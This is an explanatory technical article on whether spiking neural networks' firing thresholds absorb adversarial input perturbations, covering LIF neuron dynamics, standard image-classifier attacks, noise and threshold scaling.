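# Spiking neural networks and adversarial robustness: can firing thresholds filter out small input perturbations?

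## Spiking neurons, adversarial attacks and the robustness claim

A spiking neural network is an artificial neural network whose neurons exchange all-or-nothing pulses, or spikes, over a series of time steps. Biological neurons communicate in roughly this way, and engineers copy the design mainly to save energy. A spike always has the value 1, so the receiving neuron can read out the weight of the connection, whereas an ordinary network has to multiply two numbers. Since 2019, some researchers have argued that spikes also protect a network against adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a network misclassify it. Much of the argument depends on the firing threshold, the level that a neuron's accumulated input must reach before the neuron sends a spike. If a change to the input is too weak to move any neuron across that threshold, it should not affect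 the spikes the neurons send.

### From a conventional neuron to a spiking one

A neuron in a conventional network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron does this in one pass and stores nothing afterwards. If a slight change to the image raises the sum from 0.40 to 0.41, the output also rises from 0.40 to 0.41, and the next layer receives the extra 0.01.

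A spiking neuron forms the same weighted sum but stores it. The standard model, the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, goes back to experiments that Louis Lapicque published in 1907, which Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, recount. Lapicque drove a current into the nerve of a frog's leg and timed how long the leg took to twitch. The nerve behaved roughly like a circuit with a capacitor and a resistor: charge builds up on the one and drains away through the other. In discrete time steps, the model takes the form that Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, use:

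$$V(t+1) = \lambda V(t) + \sum_i w_i x_i(t)$$

Here $V$ is the membrane potential, the running sum that the neuron stores. The input $x_i(t)$ is 1 if the $i$-th neuron of the previous layer spikes at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of that connection. The leak factor $\lambda$ is the fraction of the potential kept from one step to the next, so a smaller $\lambda$ means more leak. With $\lambda = 1$ nothing leaks, and the neuron is a plain integrate-and-fire (IF) neuron. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, derive the factor from the underlying differential equation as $e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$, where $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step and $\tau$ is the membrane time constant.

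When $V$ reaches the threshold $V_{th}$, the neuron spikes and resets. A hard reset sets the potential to zero. A soft reset subtracts $V_{th}$, so any excess carries over to the next time step.

For example, with $\lambda = 0.9$, $V_{th} = 1$ and a constant weighted input of 0.40 per step, the potential runs through 0.40, 0.76 and 1.084, and the neuron spikes at the third step. A hard reset then returns the potential to 0, while a soft reset lowers it to 0.084. If the input is 0.41 instead, the potential runs through 0.41, 0.779 and 1.111, and the neuron still spikes at the third step, so the next layer receives the same signal. A hard reset also removes any trace of the change from the neuron, but a soft reset leaves a difference of 0.027 in the potential, which later inputs may or may not turn into a different spike.

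Published equations differ in whether they multiply the weighted input by $(1-\lambda)$, which can confuse comparisons. Some papers, including *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), include this factor. Eshraghian and colleagues note that trainable weights can absorb it, so it does not limit what a network can learn. But it matters if someone changes the leak while keeping the weights fixed. If we ignore spikes, a constant input $I$ drives the potential towards $I/(1-\lambda)$ without the factor and towards $I$ with it. In the example above, these values are 4 and 0.4, and a neuron whose potential levels off at 0.4 never fires. The equations below omit the factor.

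### Feeding and training a spiking network

A spiking network processes each input over a number of time steps, $T$, so a photograph must first be converted into a sequence. Rate encoding, also known as Poisson encoding, turns each pixel into random spikes, with brighter pixels spiking more often. Direct encoding feeds the unchanged pixel values at every time step to the first layer, which produces the spikes. An event camera's output needs no such conversion, because each pixel outputs a signal when its brightness changes and otherwise outputs nothing.

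One of the two common ways to obtain a working spiking network is conversion. In the method that Sharmin and colleagues follow, the engineer trains a conventional ReLU network, keeps its weights and replaces every ReLU with an IF neuron. Then, layer by layer, the engineer sets the threshold to the largest weighted input that the layer receives over several batches of training images. The neurons' spike rates now track the ReLU outputs when averaged over enough time steps. This can take many steps, and Sharmin and colleagues used 2,500 for their converted networks.

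The other way is to train the spiking network directly, but the threshold makes this difficult. Training uses gradient descent, in which a program computes how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the network's error, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The computation multiplies derivatives along the path from weight to output, including the derivative of a neuron's spike with respect to its potential. The spike is a step function of the potential, 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. Neftci and colleagues point out that its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is not well defined. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the result doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weight.

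A surrogate gradient gets around this. The network goes on sending real spikes, and only in the backward computation does a smooth function stand in for the missing derivative. Wang and colleagues give the arctangent version as an example:

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]}, \qquad u = V - V_{th}$$

The function peaks at the threshold and falls away on both sides, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the peak taller and narrower. So the program treats a neuron close to its threshold as sensitive and a neuron far from it as nearly inert. Neftci and colleagues surveyed a wide range of such functions in successful use and inferred that training does not depend crucially on the exact shape. (An attacker is less free to choose, since a gradient good enough for training may be a poor guide to the worst change of input.)

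Many networks combine the two methods. Sharmin and colleagues started from a converted network and trained it further with surrogate gradients, so they needed only 100 to 200 time steps. By 2025, Wang and colleagues were training networks with $T = 4$ time steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Results from the two periods therefore describe rather different networks, even when both are called LIF networks.

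### Adversarial examples and attacks

Two groups first demonstrated adversarial examples in 2013, one in image recognition and one in malware detection. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, an adversarial example is a second image $x'$ that looks the same to a person but that the network misclassifies. Wang and colleagues write the attacker's task as a constrained maximisation:

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

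The network is $f$, the loss is $L$, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Most studies measure the change pixel by pixel. With the common budget of 8/255, the attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3 percent of the range.

Nobody can search all the images within the budget, so attackers follow the gradient of the loss, taken this time with respect to the pixels and with the weights held still. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in a single step:

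$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

For every pixel, the sign of the gradient tells the attacker whether brightening or darkening raises the loss, and FGSM moves the pixel by the full budget in that direction. This would be the best possible move if the loss were a straight slope. Since it bends, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps of size $\eta$ and computes a fresh gradient at each:

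$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ clips any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The number of steps matters a good deal. Sharmin and colleagues ran PGD for 7 steps of 2/255 each, whereas the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues uses 100 steps by default.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target network, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge, but the term covers two different situations. In *Is Spiking Secure?*, Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019) let the attacker submit images to the target and read its output probabilities. Sharmin and colleagues let the attacker build adversarial images on a separately trained network with the same layout and then try them on the target. This second kind of attack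 can fail simply because the two networks have different weak spots, so its failure is weak evidence that the target is robust.

Researchers also measure success in several ways, so the same experiment can produce different figures. Suppose a network classifies 80 percent of clean images correctly and 20 percent of attacked ones. Its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack, is 20 percent, and its loss of accuracy is 60 points. The attack success rate is 75 percent if it covers only the images the network classified correctly before the attack, and 80 percent if it counts every error across all images.

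The standard defence is adversarial training, which puts attacked images into the training itself. Formally it is a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f_{\theta}(x'), y) \right]$$

The inner part searches for the image within the budget that causes the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that even this image causes little loss. In practice, a short run of PGD approximates the maximum (Wang and colleagues use 5 steps in training), so the network can only learn to resist the images that run finds.

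Other defences have worked by accident, through gradient masking. A network shows gradient masking if it looks robust because its gradients give the attacker no useful information, even though harmful images still exist within the budget. An attacker who finds those images another way breaks the defence. Sharmin and colleagues themselves note that an attack published in 2018 by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke a whole group of such defences. Spiking networks are an obvious place to suspect gradient masking because the true derivative of a spike is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who uses that derivative gets no direction to follow, and a surrogate gives only an approximate one.

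### Where the claim comes from

Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran (2018) presented *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* as the first study of how sensitive spiking networks are to adversarial examples. Comparisons with conventional networks became more common the following year, when Marchisio and colleagues attacked a spiking and a conventional network of equal size that both read handwritten digits. The conventional network's performance declined steadily as the attack went on, while the spiking network responded erratically. They concluded by asking what inside spiking networks makes them more robust to targeted attacks. They did not name the firing threshold, and their own remark on the mechanism even counts against the idea that it filters out small changes. They noted that each pixel becomes a train of spikes, so a slight change in its brightness can have unexpected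 consequences.

Sharmin, Panda and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks*, moved to larger networks and colour photographs. Their spiking networks held up better than the conventional one under black-box attack and mostly worse under white-box attack. They conjectured that the randomness in spike timing might explain the black-box advantage, and did not invoke the threshold either.

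In 2020, Sharmin and colleagues turned the observation into a claim about filtering. They attribute the robustness to two properties. First, encoding an image as spikes makes it coarser, so a change that stays within one coarse level is lost. Second, they argue that LIF and IF neurons shrink a perturbation at every layer, whereas a ReLU neuron passes it on in proportion. They call this robustness inherent, but say they have validated it only for gradient-based attacks on two families of image classifiers.

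The mathematics allows a sharper claim than any of these papers states. When an attacker changes an image, the potentials of the first-layer neurons shift a little at each time step. If no shift pushes a potential across $V_{th}$ or keeps one from reaching it, every neuron spikes exactly when it would have without the attack. The second layer receives only those spikes, so its input and everything that follows, including the network's answer, stay the same. The perturbation is removed completely, which an active ReLU neuron never does on its own. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same principle, that a spiking neuron's output changes only when its potential crosses the threshold, but treats the neurons near the threshold as the network's weak point.

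A firing threshold does filter out any perturbation that neither adds nor removes a spike. Researchers disagree about how often an attacker with a realistic perturbation budget fails to add or remove a spike that matters, and "robust" can refer to three quite different answers to that question.

### Random noise, the worst case and the attacks at hand

The weakest form of the robustness claim is that spiking networks resist random noise. Thresholds could plausibly help here, because random changes to many pixels largely cancel out in a neuron's weighted sum. For example, suppose a first-layer neuron under direct encoding covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, giving it 27 inputs, with weights of equal size $w$. If every input shifts by $\varepsilon$ up or down at random, the sum typically moves by about $\sqrt{27}\,\varepsilon w$, or $5.2\,\varepsilon w$. In the 2026 paper, Wang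 and colleagues calculate that Gaussian noise is less likely to flip a spike when the potential is further from the threshold, relative to the spread of the noise. Marchisio and colleagues tested random noise only on the spiking network, so their figures cannot show an advantage over the conventional one.

Security requires something much stronger, that no change within the budget alters the network's answer. An attacker can match the sign of each shift to the sign of the corresponding weight, which moves the sum in the same example by the full $27\,\varepsilon w$, five times as far as random noise typically does. For a neuron connected to all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio is about 55. A threshold margin (the distance between potential and threshold) that is ample against noise may therefore be far too small against an attacker. Experiments cannot establish robustness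 in this sense, however many attacks fail, because there may be a harmful image that no attack has found. Establishing it requires a mathematical guarantee that covers every image within the budget.

Experiments measure resistance only to the attacks that were tried, and this applies to the case that Sharmin and colleagues made in 2020. Robust accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on worst-case robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower that bound. Weak attacks leave the bound loose, which has been a serious problem for spiking networks. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues excluded spiking networks that had not been adversarially trained from their comparison. They explain that, with enough steps, even basic surrogate gradients often bring the attack success rate on such networks to 100 percent.

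## How the firing threshold absorbs or amplifies a small change

The simplest case to work out exactly is a single LIF neuron that receives the same weighted input $I$ at every time step. A first-layer neuron under direct encoding is in this position, because the same pixel values arrive at each step. If the potential starts at zero, it is $I$ after the first step, $\lambda I + I$ after the second and $\lambda^2 I + \lambda I + I$ after the third. Until the neuron spikes, the potential follows a geometric series:

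$$V_n = I\,(1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{n-1}) = I\,\frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda}$$

As $n$ grows, $\lambda^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the potential climbs towards $I/(1-\lambda)$ by smaller and smaller steps and never gets past it. The neuron therefore stays silent for good, however long the input lasts, whenever

$$\frac{I}{1-\lambda} < V_{th}$$

The inputs that meet this condition make up the neuron's silent zone. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $V_{th} = 1$, the zone ends at $I = 0.1$. If an attacker raises the input from 0.08 to 0.09, the potential levels off at 0.9 instead of 0.8, and the next layer receives no spikes in either case.

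Moser and Lunglmayr (2023), in *Spiking Neural Networks in the Alexiewicz Topology*, derive the silent zone for inputs that vary over time. The neuron stays silent as long as the leaky running sum of its inputs, $\sum_{i \le n} \lambda^{n-i} I_i$, stays below the threshold $V_{th}$ at every step $n$. (Their neuron also sends negative spikes, so their condition limits the sum in both directions.) An attacker's change to a silent neuron's input has no effect if the sum still stays below $V_{th}$ at every step.

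### The firing-rate staircase

Above the silent zone, the neuron spikes at the first step $n$ for which $V_n \ge V_{th}$. With a hard reset it then starts again from zero and repeats the same climb, so it spikes once every $n$ steps and its firing rate is $1/n$. Since $n$ is a whole number, the rate can't follow the input smoothly. It stays level over a range of inputs and then jumps. For $\lambda = 0.9$ and $V_{th} = 1$, the formula gives these levels:

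| Constant input $I$ | Steps per spike | Spikes per step |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.100 | never spikes | 0 |
| 0.100 to 0.192 | 8 or more | 0.125 or less |
| 0.192 to 0.213 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 0.213 to 0.244 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 0.244 to 0.291 | 5 | 0.200 |
| 0.291 to 0.369 | 4 | 0.250 |
| 0.369 to 0.526 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 0.526 to 1.000 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 1.000 and above | 1 | 1.000 |

Suppose the input rises from 0.20 to 0.21. The potential after six steps rises from 0.937 to 0.984, which is still below the threshold, so the first spike comes at step 7 as before. The threshold has completely absorbed a 5 percent change. If the input then rises half as much, from 0.21 to 0.215, the potential after six steps reaches 1.007 and the first spike comes at step 6. Over 42 steps the neuron now fires seven times instead of six, so a 2.4 percent change in the input has changed the output by 17 percent. The first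 spike moves from step 7 to step 6 at an input of about 0.2134, so when the input is just below that value, a tiny increase is enough to change the output.

This complicates the argument of Sharmin and colleagues that spiking neurons diminish a perturbation at every layer. A change that keeps the input on the same level of the staircase has no effect on the firing rate, but a change that crosses an edge makes the rate jump. Between the lowest input on the seven-step level and the lowest on the two-step level, the input grows by a factor of 2.7 and the firing rate by a factor of 3.5, so this neuron slightly amplifies relative changes over the range as a whole. An increase of 0.005 crosses the next edge for about 23 percent of the inputs on the seven-step level and has no effect on the rest, but an attacker who can choose which neurons to perturb can target the ones in that 23 percent.

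The reset rule also matters, because a soft reset keeps the amount by which the potential overshoots the threshold. Inputs of 0.20 and 0.21 both produce the first spike at step 7, but the overshoot is 0.043 for the first and 0.096 for the second. The larger overshoot brings the second spike forward from step 14 to step 13. With a soft reset, a change that a hard reset would erase can therefore shift the next spike. The overshoot occurs only because input arrives in discrete jumps. Moser and Lunglmayr (2024) note in *On Leaky-Integrate-and Fire as Spike-Train-Quantization Operator* that in continuous time, without sudden input pulses, the potential is exactly at the threshold when the neuron spikes, so the two resets give the same result.

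### Rounding to whole thresholds

For a neuron without leak, the staircase is exactly the result of rounding. *Integrate-and-Fire from a Mathematical and Signal Processing Perspective* (2025) states a theorem that integrate-and-fire is equivalent to adding up the input, rounding the running total toward zero to a whole number of thresholds, and outputting the differences between successive rounded totals. With $\lambda = 1$, $V_{th} = 1$ and a soft reset, an input of 0.21 per step adds up to 2.1 over ten steps and produces two spikes. An input of 0.29 adds up to 2.9 and also produces two spikes, although they come earlier. An input of 0.30 adds up to 3 and produces a third spike.

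For the leaky neuron, Moser and Lunglmayr turn the same idea into a bound. They measure the size of a signal by the largest absolute value that its leaky running sum ever reaches. Write $d_{in}$ for the difference between two inputs on this measure and $d_{out}$ for the difference between the two resulting spike trains, with each spike counted as one threshold's worth of signal. Then

$$d_{in} - 2V_{th} \;\le\; d_{out} \;\le\; d_{in} + 2V_{th}$$

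The left-hand side allows the neuron to absorb a difference of up to $2V_{th}$, and the right-hand side allows it to amplify a negligible difference to nearly $2V_{th}$. A large perturbation passes through mostly intact, because $2V_{th}$ is small in comparison. The bounds are symmetric, so they give no reason to expect more absorption than amplification.

They also prove a sharper bound for perturbations of at most one threshold. Such a perturbation can change the output by at most one threshold without leak, while the worst-case change with leak is between two and three thresholds. These results assume a particular reset, in which the neuron subtracts as many whole thresholds as the potential contains and sends a correspondingly larger spike. In their simulations, only this reset reliably kept the rounding error below one threshold, so the bounds don't automatically apply to the hard-reset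 networks used in most robustness experiments.

*Smooth Exact Gradient Descent Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Klos and Memmesheimer, 2023) shows that a different neuron model can partly avoid these jumps. A LIF neuron's potential can level off just as it reaches the threshold, and an arbitrarily small change in a weight can then make a spike appear in the middle of a run. Klos and Memmesheimer instead use a quadratic integrate-and-fire neuron, whose potential speeds up as it rises, as in biological neurons. Its spikes shift gradually when the input changes, and they appear or vanish only at the very end of the run, when they can no longer affect anything. They wanted to make training easier and did not test attacks, but their result shows that the abruptness is a property of the LIF model rather than of spiking in general.

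### How likely noise is to flip a spike

Real potentials vary from step to step, so it is more useful to ask how far a neuron is from its threshold at a given moment. Suppose that random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds to the potential just before the neuron compares it with the threshold. The noise causes a spike flip, adding or removing a spike, if it carries the potential across. In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues give one formula for potentials above the threshold and one for potentials below it. Because the Gaussian curve is symmetric, the two reduce to a single expression:

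$$P_{flip} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{|V_{th} - V|}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The probability of a flip depends only on the threshold margin $|V_{th}-V|$ divided by the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a neuron with a margin of 0.3 has about a 0.1 percent chance of flipping, and one with a margin of 0.02 has about a 42 percent chance. The maximum is 50 percent, for a neuron exactly at the threshold.

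That steep fall explains why a threshold can look like a good noise filter, and why some training methods try to widen the margin. But even at about 0.1 percent, in a layer of 10,000 neurons that all had a margin of 0.3, about 13 would flip at each time step.

Kolesnikov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026), in *General aspects of internal noise in spiking neural networks*, measured such flips in a single simulated neuron with the same leak factor and threshold as the example above, but with a soft reset. They fed it a smooth wave, added noise to either the input or the potential, and compared the spikes with those from a noise-free run. Some spikes failed even at a noise intensity of 0.01, a standard deviation of about 0.14. With a purely positive wave, even strong noise removed only about 30 percent of the original spikes, and it added roughly as many false spikes as it removed correct ones.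 They infer that a network that relies mainly on total spike counts should be largely resilient to noise.

The inference is reasonable for noise, which is as likely to add spikes as to remove them. But an attacker who wants to raise a neuron's spike count will look for a change that only adds spikes, so no removed spikes offset the added ones.

### Stochastic resonance

Noise can also undo the filtering. The inputs 0.08 and 0.09 both lie inside the silent zone, with potentials that settle at 0.8 and 0.9, so without noise the neuron's output is identical for both. With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the settled neuron has a 2 percent chance of spiking at the next step for 0.08 and a 16 percent chance for 0.09. Over enough time steps, the spike counts differ, which passes the difference between the inputs to the next layer.

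This is an example of stochastic resonance, which McDonnell and Abbott (2009), in *What Is Stochastic Resonance?*, define broadly as noise improving how a system passes on a signal. It can't happen in a linear system. Its signature is that performance peaks at an intermediate level of noise, as it does in the example above. At $\sigma = 0.01$ the neuron practically never spikes for either input. At $\sigma = 1$ its chances of spiking are 42 and 46 percent for the two inputs, so the 14-point gap has shrunk to 4 points, and at $\sigma = 10$ the gap has almost disappeared.

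Roberto Benzi introduced the term "stochastic resonance" in 1980 for a proposed explanation of the ice ages. In 1993 other researchers found the effect in touch-sensitive cells in the tail of a crayfish. *Stochastic Resonance in Organic Electronic Devices* reports that they applied weak pulses to the cells, and added noise made the cells' spikes follow the pulses more clearly. McDonnell and Abbott point out that both signal and noise came from outside the animal, so the experiment doesn't prove that neurons use their own noise this way. Engineers had long used the same principle in dithering, where they add a little noise to a sound or image before rounding it to digital levels.

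The threshold reliably filters out perturbations in the silent zone only if the network has no randomness. Any randomness in the potentials, including the kind that rate encoding introduces, lets through some of what the threshold would have blocked. The noise adds no information about the perturbation, but it can push the potential over a threshold that was too high for the perturbation to cross alone.

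Close to the threshold, noise has the opposite effect. A noise-free neuron whose potential moves from 0.99 to 1.01 goes from certainly silent to certainly spiking. With $\sigma = 0.1$, its probability of spiking rises only from 46 to 54 percent. Wang and colleagues use this effect as part of a defence. They approximate the change in spike probability for a small shift $\Delta V$ as

$$\Delta P \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi(z)\,\Delta V, \qquad z = \frac{V_{th}-V}{\sigma}$$

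for noise with zero mean, where $\phi$ is the bell curve itself. When they differentiate this with respect to $\sigma$, they obtain a factor of $z^2 - 1$. So more noise makes the neuron less sensitive only if its potential lies within one standard deviation of the threshold. Further away it makes the neuron more sensitive, which is what happened to the neuron at 0.8. Noise softens the jump at the threshold, and in exchange the neuron loses some of its silence elsewhere.

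### An attack is not noise

Everything so far has taken the shift in the potential as given. As the 27-input example showed, an attacker who matches each change to the sign of its weight shifts the sum much further than random noise does, and the gap grows with the number of inputs. Take a neuron connected to 1,024 pixels, the number in a 32-by-32 greyscale image, with weights of 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative. Let every pixel change by $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about 0.031. If the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift in the weighted sum is

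$$\sqrt{1024} \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.05$$

If the signs match those of the weights, it is

$$1024 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.6$$

The pixel changes are the same size in both cases. With a threshold of 1 and a margin of 0.3, the random change would have to be six times its typical size to cross the margin, and the chance of that is about one in a billion according to the flip formula. The aligned change takes a neuron from a potential of zero to well past its threshold in a single time step.

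It is also possible to turn the calculation round and ask for the smallest per-pixel change that closes the margin in one step:

$$\varepsilon_{min} = \frac{|V_{th}-V|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

For a margin of 0.3, this comes to $0.3/51.2$, or about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255. Random changes would have to be about 48 levels to produce a typical shift of the same size. This neuron would therefore look very stable in a test with random noise of, say, 8 levels, but the result would be almost no evidence of how it responds to an attack with a budget of 2 levels.

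The aligned sum comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced FGSM. They also ran a control experiment comparing training on random noise with training on the attack. A conventional network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of FGSM images. Training on images with a random $\pm\varepsilon$ added to each pixel barely helped, with 86.2 percent still misclassified, whereas training on FGSM images lowered the figure to 17.9 percent.

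Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison from a single sum to whole classifiers. If the boundary between two classes is not too curved, random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change the answer, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 1,024 inputs that factor is 32, the same as the ratio of 1.6 to 0.05. An attacker restricted to a randomly chosen 1 percent of the possible directions needs a perturbation only about ten times the worst-case size, which may still be invisible.

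In a network with many neurons, one set of pixel changes can't align with all their weights at once, a limit on the attacker that the single-neuron calculation leaves out. A perturbation designed for one neuron acts as noise on a second neuron whose weights have unrelated signs, shifting it by about 0.05. But the attacker can compromise by changing each pixel in the direction that suits the majority of the neurons. If ten neurons with unrelated weights all need a push in a chosen direction, this still moves each of them by about 0.4 on average, and with a hundred neurons the average is about 0.13. Those shifts are too small to flip every neuron but large enough to flip the ones near their thresholds.

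The calculation is exact only for one neuron's weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested that whole networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this. The networks it examines switch between linear pieces more often along the direction of an FGSM attack than along a random direction. The aligned sum explains how an attacker can move a neuron's potential a long way with small pixel changes, but it doesn't explain what the rest of the network does with the resulting spikes.

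### Does a higher threshold help?

Raising the threshold can suppress larger perturbations, but it also suppresses weak parts of the signal. With $V_{th} = 2$ instead of 1 and the same weights, the silent zone and every level of the staircase become twice as wide. A neuron that used to fire for inputs between 0.1 and 0.2 no longer does, whether those inputs come from an attacker or from the picture.

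If the weights can grow too, the gain can disappear. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its threshold by the same positive number $c$ doesn't change when it spikes. Every weighted input is $c$ times as large, so the potential at every step is $cV$, and $cV \ge cV_{th}$ exactly when $V \ge V_{th}$. A hard reset to zero is unaffected, and a soft reset subtracts $cV_{th}$, so the potential stays $c$ times as large. In the running example with $c = 5$, an input of 0.20 becomes 1.0 and the threshold becomes 5. The potential is 4.69 after six steps and 5.22 after seven, so the first spike still comes at step 7. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) proves the general result for a layer of LIF neurons, where each neuron can have its own factor.

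The attacker's perturbation passes through the same weights, so it grows by the same factor. The aligned shift of 1.6 becomes 8, the margin of 0.3 becomes 1.5, and $\varepsilon_{min}$ stays at 1.5 brightness levels. A threshold of 5 therefore offers no more protection than a threshold of 1 if the weights are five times as large. Only the ratio of the threshold to the weights matters, so readers cannot tell how far the neurons are from firing if a paper reports $V_{th}$ but not the weights.

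Practitioners use this equivalence. *L4-Norm Weight Adjustments for Converted Spiking Neural Networks* (2021) calculates a new threshold for each neuron, then scales the neuron's weights by the inverse amount instead, so that a whole layer can share one threshold. A ReLU network tolerates weight scaling well without a matching threshold change, because multiplying a neuron's positive sum by some factor multiplies its output by the same factor. A spiking network doesn't, and *Optimizing the energy consumption of spiking neural networks for neuromorphic applications* (2019) warns that if activations are small, a conventional network that works perfectly can become completely silent when converted to a spiking one.

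In practice, the choice of threshold affects a network trained from scratch, even though training can adjust the weights to suit it, because the initial weights aren't rescaled to match the threshold. According to *Spatio-Temporal Backpropagation for Training High-performance Spiking Neural Networks* (2017), the size of the weights relative to the threshold decides whether a network starts out in a workable state. If an engineer raises the threshold but draws the initial weights from the same distribution, fewer neurons spike at the start.

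The surrogate gradient causes a second difference. Suppose it is a rectangle of width 1 centred on the threshold, so that only neurons with potentials between 0.5 and 1.5 pass on a gradient when $V_{th} = 1$. If the weights and the threshold are multiplied by 5 but the rectangle's width stays at 1, it covers potentials from 4.5 to 5.5. On the original scale that is 0.9 to 1.1, so most of the neurons that passed on a gradient before no longer do. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) calls this gradient starvation, and calls the reverse, at low thresholds, gradient flood. Making the width proportional to the threshold keeps the same neurons inside the rectangle, but the gradients then become too large when the threshold is low and too small when it is high.

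Some training schemes make initial spiking and learning less dependent on the threshold. *Going Deeper With Directly-Trained Larger Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) rescales the neurons' inputs to balance them against the threshold. Without such a correction, raising $V_{th}$ from 0.5 to 2 also changes how many neurons spike at the start of training and how many of them learn. If the network with the higher threshold is more robust to attack, its wider silent zone is only one possible reason.

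## How leak, time steps and spike timing affect a perturbation

How far a perturbation has moved the potential by the time the neuron compares it with the threshold depends on the leak and on how long the perturbation lasts. To follow it, run the same neuron twice, once on the clean input and once on the attacked one. Let $\delta(t)$ be the difference between the two weighted inputs at step $t$, and $d(t)$ the difference between the two potentials. Subtracting one LIF equation from the other gives

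$$d(t+1) = \lambda\, d(t) + \delta(t)$$

The image itself has dropped out. A single pulse of size $\delta$ shrinks to $\lambda^k\delta$ after $k$ further steps. A disturbance that repeats at every step builds up in the same way as a constant input, to $\delta(1-\lambda^n)/(1-\lambda)$ after $n$ steps and towards $\delta/(1-\lambda)$ in the long run. Other disturbances fall in between:

| Disturbance in the weighted input | Effect on the potential, $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
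|---|---|---|---|
| One pulse of $\delta$, five steps later | $\delta$ | $0.59\,\delta$ | $0.03\,\delta$ |
| $\delta$ at every step, after many steps $n$ | $n\delta$ | $10\,\delta$ | $2\,\delta$ |
| $\delta$ with alternating sign | $\delta$ or 0 | $0.53\,\delta$ | $0.67\,\delta$ |
| Independent noise with standard deviation $\delta$ | $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$ | $2.3\,\delta$ | $1.2\,\delta$ |
| For comparison, a constant signal $I$ | $nI$ | $10\,I$ | $2\,I$ |

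An attacked photograph under direct encoding belongs in the second row, because the first layer receives the same altered pixels at every step. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the accumulated perturbation five times smaller, but it shrinks the signal from the original picture by the same factor. If training then makes the weights five times larger so that the neuron still fires, the perturbation returns to $10\,\delta$. Against this kind of attack, more leak is much like a higher threshold, since larger weights can cancel the effect of either.

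Leak helps against a brief disturbance. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a pulse has almost vanished after five steps, so an attacker who can alter only one step of a sequence has to do so shortly before the neuron would come close to its threshold. When the noise changes at every step, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.5 halves the noise in the potential but cuts a constant signal to a fifth. This is because the stronger leak removes old noise along with the earlier signal that would have averaged the noise out.

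All of this is exact until one of the two runs spikes. If both spike at the same step, a hard reset erases the difference and a soft reset preserves it. If only one spikes, the difference suddenly becomes large. In the earlier example with inputs of 0.21 and 0.215, the potentials after six steps are 0.984 and 1.007, a difference of 0.023. The second run then spikes and resets to zero, which puts it 0.984 below the first, a difference about 42 times as large.

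The number of time steps matters too, even when the input is constant. Suppose a neuron has no leak, a threshold of 1 and a soft reset, and that the inputs across a layer are spread evenly. With $T = 4$, raising every input by 0.01 adds a spike in about 4 percent of the neurons, and each added spike raises that neuron's firing rate by 0.25. With $T = 100$, the same change adds one spike in practically every neuron and raises each rate by 0.01. The average change in rate is 0.01 in both cases. Fewer steps make the effect of a perturbation rarer and more abrupt, which helps against random changes more than against an attacker who can pick the 4 percent. (Under rate encoding, $T$ also controls how much random sampling noise the input carries.)

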